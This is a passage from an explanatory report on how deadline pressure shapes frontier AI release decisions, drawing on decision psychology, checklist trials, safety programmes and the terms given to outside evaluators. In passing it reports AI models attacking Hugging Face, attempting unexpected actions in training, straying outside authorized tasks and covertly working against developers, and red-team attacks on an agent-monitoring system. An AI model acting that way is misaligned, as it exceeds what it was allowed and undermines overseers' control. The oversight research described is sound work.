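or about 14%. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind lowers it to about 9%. But passing a test that only 20% of dangerous models pass would lower it to about 3%. A hurried team may choose the second easy test because it is ready to run, and feel equally reassured by it.

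Fluent documents could make this worse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that when AI helps to write safety documents, the argument can look coherent even though nobody properly understands it. A chief executive who reads such a document the night before a launch is unlikely to notice the problem.

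A critic with real standing should make early closure less likely, and companies differ in whether they have one. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing team, has said publicly that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Someone who says this in public is unlikely to keep quiet about an odd test result, although his remarks were not about a particular release.

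At the other end, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can challenge management about risk. Under Amazon's written rules, a report of a dangerous capability goes to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The score reflects what Amazon has written down, and its staff may argue more freely in practice.

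Early closure is therefore plausible. Releases clearly involve ambiguous results, but nobody has shown that approvers stop looking sooner when a date is close.

### When there is too much to read

Hurried people concentrate on the information they think matters most. The system card for Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long and would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page, so most approvers presumably rely on summaries and a few scores.

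Developers choose some of these scores long before anyone is in a hurry. OpenAI's tests measure proxies for dangers that can't be measured directly. For example, testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, but they can see whether it solves hacking exercises. Some proxies can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it is above one. OpenAI then looks at further evidence and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

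A deadline could give proxy tests more influence over a release decision, even if everyone involved distrusts them. These tests are designed to be run at scale, but people need time to produce the other evidence, which includes human experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and resource-intensive evaluations by outside organizations.

A single measure can mislead because a model may improve in one way and get worse in another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized task and stopping it from giving up too easily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task. OpenAI noticed this and held the model back, so relying on headline measures is plausible but not inevitable.

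### When waiting seems useless

An executive may think that a model is risky but that delaying it is pointless, because a rival will soon release one just as dangerous. According to conflict theory, people who have lost hope of a better option avoid the problem. They may pass the decision to someone else, which is easy when one group advises, another decides and a third oversees. Or they may convince themselves that the launch is safer than it is.

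When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Such a belief can be right or wrong, depending on the danger. Imagine that a model has a 3% chance of causing a serious accident, and that two more weeks of work would lower this to 1%. A rival is certain to release a model with its own 3% chance. The chance of at least one accident is then

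Release now: 1 − 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 5.9%

Wait: 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4.0%

Waiting removes almost two percentage points of risk, even though the rival does not wait. But if the danger is a criminal who needs only one capable model, he can use the rival's, and waiting achieves very little. An executive who says "they will release theirs anyway" is making a strategic judgment if she has asked which danger she faces, but may be avoiding the problem if she has not.

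There is little evidence that people respond to stress with defensive avoidance. OpenAI and Anthropic also both held models back in 2026 while worrying about their competitors, so their leaders think waiting is worthwhile at least some of the time. Individual executives may still have avoided a painful decision, but that is a weak explanation for releases in general.

### Panic, cortisol and rigidity

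Hypervigilance requires a person to believe that time is about to run out. A planned launch rarely creates that belief, because the date is known weeks ahead and the company can move it. Emergencies are more likely to create it. In one incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

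Even then, people won't necessarily panic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 provided for safety drills and a fast-track process for emergencies. Someone who follows a rehearsed procedure may search briefly but well, as people did in the naval experiment that challenged conflict theory. Panic in an emergency is plausible, but nobody has published evidence of it at an AI developer.

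Cortisol is unlikely to explain a bad launch. It peaks within about 40 minutes of a shock, while companies assess a model over days or weeks. Its effects on risk-taking and patience in laboratory studies are also small or uncertain, and people with authority tend to have lower cortisol. An executive who approves a model right after a heated phone call could be an exception. Lost sleep is a more likely problem because its effects build up over a long launch, but no developer publishes data on how much its approvers sleep.

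Threat rigidity predicts that a company in danger will use less information, leave control to fewer people and fall back on what it knows. In some ways OpenAI did the reverse after its models attacked Hugging Face. It started rewriting its framework and let outside assessors in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

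These changes followed a public scandal, and OpenAI has said that the outside assessments also support its commitments under an agreement with the White House. The changes show how the company reacted to political and legal danger. It may react differently to a rival that is about to overtake it, when the familiar response could be another fast launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts "rapid model development over safety", but no court has tested that claim yet. Direct tests of threat rigidity have also had mixed results, even in industries that researchers know far better.

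### Could the leaders simply be right?

Leaders may release models quickly because they have thought it through and decided that releasing early is better. An early launch brings in money, attracts staff and exposes faults that no test would find. If a careful company waits and a careless one releases first, customers may end up with the worse model. A leader who believed this would set an early date, cut the tests that teach her least and announce the result with confidence. The public record could look almost the same if she had panicked or stopped thinking.

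Sound reasoning can still lead to a choice that harms other people. Suppose another week of tests would cost a company €100 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point. If an accident would cost the company €10 billion, the week is worth

0.005 × €10 billion = €50 million

and the company gains by launching. If the accident would cost everyone together €100 billion, the week is worth €500 million and the company should wait. A calm, rested leader who counts only the company's losses will launch. Her judgment is working properly, and giving her more sleep or a quieter office would not change her answer.

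Some observations would help to tell pressure from a deliberate choice.

| Observation | If leaders judged that speed pays | If pressure distorted the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made months earlier | They chose the short schedule then | They planned longer tests and dropped them late |
| Which tests they cut | The least informative | Whichever were slowest or came last |
| More dangerous models | Get more time | Get the same time as any other |
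| A bad result just before launch | Can move the date | Leads to a search for reasons to ignore it |
| Their view afterwards | They would do the same again | They wish they had waited |

None of these is conclusive on its own. A team might drop planned tests late because it learned that a rival was closer than it had thought, which would be a good reason to reconsider. Regret is useful evidence only if it doesn't depend on the outcome. Almost anyone regrets a launch that ended in disaster, so regret about a launch that went well is the most informative.

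The public statements of 2026 do not settle the matter. *Who Can Say No?* records that in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to take the same first step of letting in outside evaluators. A leader can call for a slowdown without regretting her own launches, because she can think each one was right as long as her rivals kept going and still want everyone to slow down together. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI comes closer to regret, since he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches before he objected to how the company handled them, but he did not make the final decisions.

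Leaders' forecasts would be better evidence. Before each launch, the leaders approving it could write down the chance that the tests had missed a serious fault. If they wrote 5% each time, they should expect about one such fault in 20 launches. If those forecasts were accurate and the launches independent, four or more would occur only about 1.6% of the time. To separate pressure from ordinary optimism, researchers would have to check whether the forecasts were worse for hurried launches than unhurried ones.

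### What nobody has studied

No published study appears to have measured how well people inside AI developers make release decisions, with or without a deadline. Barrett and colleagues state that such decisions are increasingly made under time pressure, but they were designing a method, not observing a developer. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI model to write code for its robots. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the safety argument, but have not yet given them to anyone.

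*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half of the 20 who gave clear answers expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and some mentioned commercial pressure to sell them. These predictions about future releases do not show how well companies made past release decisions.

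Researchers would also need a standard to judge the decisions by. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, and OpenAI calls them an aspiration. Without an agreed standard, two researchers could read the same file and disagree about whether the approver had enough evidence.

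The assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November 2026 are not studying these decisions either. According to ITPro, they examine the models, the training and the monitoring. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts one of them, Apollo Research, it has to inform the company before any substantive conversation, so OpenAI would know about the contact before the employee could explain why she thought her managers had rushed a decision. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these arrangements.

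## What protects decisions when time is short

A remedy for hurried decisions has to match what goes wrong. A checklist can remind a nurse of a step she would have forgotten, but it can't give a software tester another week. Researchers have run experiments on remedies for missed steps, stress and settling on an answer too soon, but the methods for protecting tests from a deadline come mostly from practice in dangerous industries.

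### Checklists for missed steps

In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues had 17 surgical teams handle 106 simulated operating-room emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly assigned half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest. The teams missed 6% of the key steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them.

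A checklist matters more as the number of steps grows. In an emergency with ten key steps, a team with those error rates would complete all ten about 54% of the time with a checklist (0.94¹⁰) and 7% of the time without one (0.77¹⁰), assuming that missing one step doesn't make a team more likely to miss another.

Other simulations found similar benefits. In a surgical ward, a similar aid cut the share of critical steps that teams missed from 33% to 10%, according to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*. *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* reports that teams scored 82% with a checklist and 56% without, though it covered only 24 run-throughs. These results fit the finding that stress harms working memory most when people have a lot to remember.

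But putting a checklist on the wall may achieve very little. In *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) ran 100 simulations at 22 primary care centres in Sweden. Staff treated a dummy for dangerously low blood sugar or a severe reaction to a wasp sting. Some teams, chosen at random, were briefly introduced to checklist posters and then had them in the room during the simulation.

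The posters made no difference to whether teams carried out the ten treatments the researchers looked for. Teams with posters treated low blood sugar about two minutes sooner, but they were no faster with the other nine. With ten independent comparisons, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Many of the teams' problems were with equipment. They used the adrenaline injector wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions, sometimes upside down, and had trouble finding the glucose in 9 of 49 cases. A checklist line that reads "give adrenaline" doesn't prevent someone from misusing the injector. Yet 90% of participants with checklists said they would use them in a real case, so a checklist's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

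### What happens when hospitals have to use them

Hospitals also use checklists for routine operations, where the danger is forgetting an antibiotic or operating on the wrong limb rather than panicking. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the best-known checklist in 2008. The table shows how many patients died before and after hospitals adopted it or a similar checklist.

| Hospitals | How they adopted it | Deaths before | Deaths after |
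|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the WHO's own study | As part of the study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 in Ontario, Canada | With compulsory public reporting | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| 14 in South Carolina | Voluntary programme with coaching | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 others in South Carolina | Did not complete the programme | 3.5% | 3.71% |

The Ontario figures come from *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), which compared more than 200,000 operations before and after hospitals introduced checklists. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed (3.86% before, 3.82% after). The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to no fall.

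The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard objected that three months was too short to see an effect, and that he thought governments should probably not make checklists compulsory yet. The title refers to the hospitals' claims that they used the checklist in nearly every operation.

Later observations at a large Canadian teaching hospital support his doubts about those claims. Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations and interviewed nurses for *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024). The nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon had made a cut. Teams rarely held the discussion that should end each operation, but the form always recorded it as done. Managers wanted 100% of records complete, and a nurse who left a box empty could have the form returned as an error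 weeks later.

These observations show how a hospital can report a check that nobody made. An AI company that demands a completed safety form by launch day could run into the same problem. But the observations come from one hospital, years after the Ontario study, so they can't show why that study found so little.

In South Carolina, hospitals in a voluntary twelve-step programme adapted the surgical checklist to their own needs, tried it on a small scale and coached their staff, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Deaths fell in the hospitals that finished the programme and rose slightly in the rest of the state, but the hospitals that finished may also be better run in other ways. Surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms after the checklist was introduced, but *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing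 Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* notes that it was part of a wider national safety programme.

The meta-analyses reviewed in *Safety of surgery* agree that surgical checklists are associated with fewer deaths and complications, but the review rates confidence in their results as critically low. The evidence for crisis checklists is stronger because researchers have tested them in randomised trials, though mostly with mannequins rather than patients. Teams probably also need to practise using them.

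### Practising under stress

Stress exposure training prepares people for stress. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then learn skills such as controlling their breathing or attention, and finally practise their task while the trainer adds noise, time pressure or another stressor. The method grew out of stress inoculation training, which therapists developed to help people cope with anxiety.

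In 1996, Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation training, with 1,837 participants in total. The correlation between training and performance under stress was about 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than roughly 73% of untrained people. Training had a larger effect on performance anxiety, which it reduced with a correlation of about 0.5.

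The smaller figure matters more here because people can feel calmer without deciding better. Many of the studies also concerned ordinary anxieties, such as fear of exams or public speaking. Three of the four researchers, James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas, later developed stress exposure training, so they had an interest in its success.

In 2001 the same three researchers found that the benefit carried over when participants faced a new stressor or a new task. This is encouraging because nobody can rehearse every crisis, but the tasks were simple laboratory ones.

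Newer trials have used more realistic tasks. In 2011, McClernon and colleagues taught 30 people with no flying experience to use a flight simulator, and exposed half of them to the cold pressor test during the lesson. Those trained under stress later flew a real aircraft more smoothly than the others in a stressful flight. The same year, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans reported a study of 27 police officers, some of whom practised shooting at opponents who could fire back with coloured cartridges. After training, these officers shot as accurately under pressure as without it, and still did four months later. Officers who had practised on cardboard targets shot less accurately under pressure.

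These trials trained people for tasks with a clear goal, such as flying a plane or firing a gun. None trained people to decide which of two interpretations of an odd test result is right, as a company's leaders may have to. Stress training therefore seems better suited to staff who have to shut down a misbehaving AI model within minutes than to the executives who approve a launch.

### Reasons to look again

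In the early closure experiments, people relied less on first impressions when they expected to answer for their judgments. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people judged better when they expected to explain how they had reached their judgments (process accountability), but not when they expected others to look only at the results.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly if they learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. Otherwise they tend to defend what they have already decided or adopt the audience's view. A safety team that reports to an executive who has announced a launch date knows what the executive wants to hear, so accountability is less likely to make the team self-critical.

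Judging people by their process does not always work best. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported on an experiment in which more than 1,000 people made forecasts for ten months. Those who had to answer for their accuracy did better than those who had to answer for their methods, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters could learn from events because many of their forecasts soon proved right or wrong. An executive who approves a few risky launches a year gets much less feedback. Judging her by her process still seems better, but no experiment has tested this for decisions like hers.

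People can also look for reasons against their first answer. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed students two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Students usually found fault with whichever study contradicted their view, and telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

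Doctors can benefit from a similar exercise. In a 2010 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, trainee doctors who had recently seen one disease were too ready to diagnose it in patients with similar symptoms. They corrected many of these mistakes when they reviewed each case, listed the findings for and against their diagnosis, and considered alternatives. This is direct evidence that considering alternatives can make judgments more accurate, though the doctors had time to do it.

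Telling doctors to slow down has worked less well. The Canadian trainees whom Norman and colleagues told to be careful were no more accurate than those told to work quickly. In 2019 O'Sullivan and Schofield tested "SLOW," a set of prompts to stop and reconsider, and found no significant improvement in diagnosis. In 2014 Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognize biases and force themselves to look for other diagnoses, and that didn't measurably help either. So a specific exercise on the case at hand may help even when a general lesson about bias doesn't.

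There is good evidence that other methods change what people think or write down, but much less that they improve decisions. For example, in 1975 Michael Hoyt and Janis had women who had signed up for an exercise class fill in Janis and Mann's balance sheet, and found that they attended more often. This shows that the women stuck to their decision, but not that they had chosen well, and sticking to a bad decision would do harm.

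In a premortem, a method Gary Klein devised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, and that it mattered little whether they imagined looking back or looking forward. The experiment is often cited as evidence that premortems improve the ability to identify the causes of future outcomes by 30%, but Mitchell and colleagues could not check whether the extra reasons were correct, since the events were mostly imaginary or still to come.

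In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested premortems on 178 students who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That drop made their assessment more accurate only if the plan was bad.

Asking for more reasons can even make judgment worse. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of ways a historical war could have ended differently, to reduce their feeling that they had known the result all along. Thinking of ten ways made this feeling stronger than thinking of two. People found it hard to think of ten, and seem to have concluded from the difficulty that the war could hardly have ended otherwise. Similarly, a team that has to list ten ways its product could fail may run out after four and feel reassured. It would probably do better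 to find two serious ones and check them.

### Keeping time for tests

None of this helps if the tests never happen. The simplest protection is a minimum testing period that the company can't shorten when earlier work runs late. The table shows what this would be worth in the earlier example, where a late project had only one of its four planned weeks of testing left.

| What the company does | Useful weeks of testing | Faults found |
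|---|---|---|
| Keeps the date | 1 | 39% |
| Keeps the date but also tests for two weeks during building, half of it on parts that later change | 2 | 63% |
| Moves the date by two weeks to keep three weeks of testing | 3 | 78% |

Testing early recovers part of the loss without a delay. How much it recovers depends on how far the product changes afterwards.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned protected testing time to companies. The nearest evidence is the study of patent examiners, who searched less when promotion cut their hours. It implies that people with more time would search more, but a team can spend weeks protected for testing on building the product if nobody keeps the testers' work separate.

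Someone also needs the authority to stop a launch, and it should not be the person responsible for the date. After the loss of Columbia, investigators told NASA to create an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Their model was the US Navy, which had set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine's project manager may choose only among options that separate technical experts have accepted. The only submarine the Navy has lost since then, the Scorpion, had not been certified under the programme.

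This record is impressive, but it comes from one organization that changed many things at once, and nobody knows how many submarines would have sunk without SUBSAFE. The authority also has to work in practice. An engineer who is formally allowed to stop a launch may find reasons to let it go ahead if their promotion depends on the launch's manager. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders who give final approval also run the business, although OpenAI's leaders did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

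Before seeing any test results, companies can also write down which results would stop a launch. Experiments support this, though they didn't involve deadlines. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people choose between a man and a woman for police chief, one with street experience and the other with more education. People tended to decide that the job required whichever of these the man had. When they had to commit to their criteria before seeing the candidates, they stopped favouring him. Similarly, an approver who wants to launch a model could decide that the tests it passed were the important ones, unless she has already said which tests matter. But written criteria cover only dangers somebody has thought of, and a company under pressure can rewrite them.

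### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators could protect both the tests and the interpretation of results, but they often face the same deadline as the company's staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluators of AI models often get little time and limited access and information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated it under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

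Anthropic has since given METR much better terms. On 15 October 2026, Reuters reported, it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

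Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That comparison is somewhat generous, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas regulators send inspectors whether or not a bank wants them. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom than METR. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

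OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz has collected their terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
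| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators "employee-like access," according to Boise State Public Radio. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls well short of that promise, and he notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have reason to resent the company, but they also worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

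Review outside the launch window eases the time limit for some questions. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems needs less time when a new model arrives, like the well-prepared executives in Eisenhardt's fast firms. Some safeguards also protect successive models, so evaluators can test them between launches. METR's *Updates* (2026) records that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can fix these before its next launch.

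A periodic review may also be easier to publish freely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies' internal use of AI over a fixed period, and METR says the companies had no right to approve its publication.

But a continuing review can't replace the last check of a finished model. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, after the model launched in February. Its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Criticism that takes two or three months can improve the next model's tests, but it comes too late for any model released in the meantime. Short pilots also create deadlines. If Transluce finds something odd in its fifth week, it has one week left to investigate, unless OpenAI extends the work.

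The terms also limit what Apollo can learn and publish about whether a release was rushed. Besides restricting which employees Apollo can talk to, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester said that her manager had cut a test to meet a deadline, and nobody had written this down, Apollo might have to leave it out. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

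Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models. This could help show whether bad results change those decisions when a release date is near.

The published terms give evaluators rights to see and report things, but none mentions a right to delay a launch, so evaluators' influence on a particular release depends on whether they can speak before it happens. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff. A critical report a week before a launch could still persuade a company to wait, particularly if its customers and regulators can read it.
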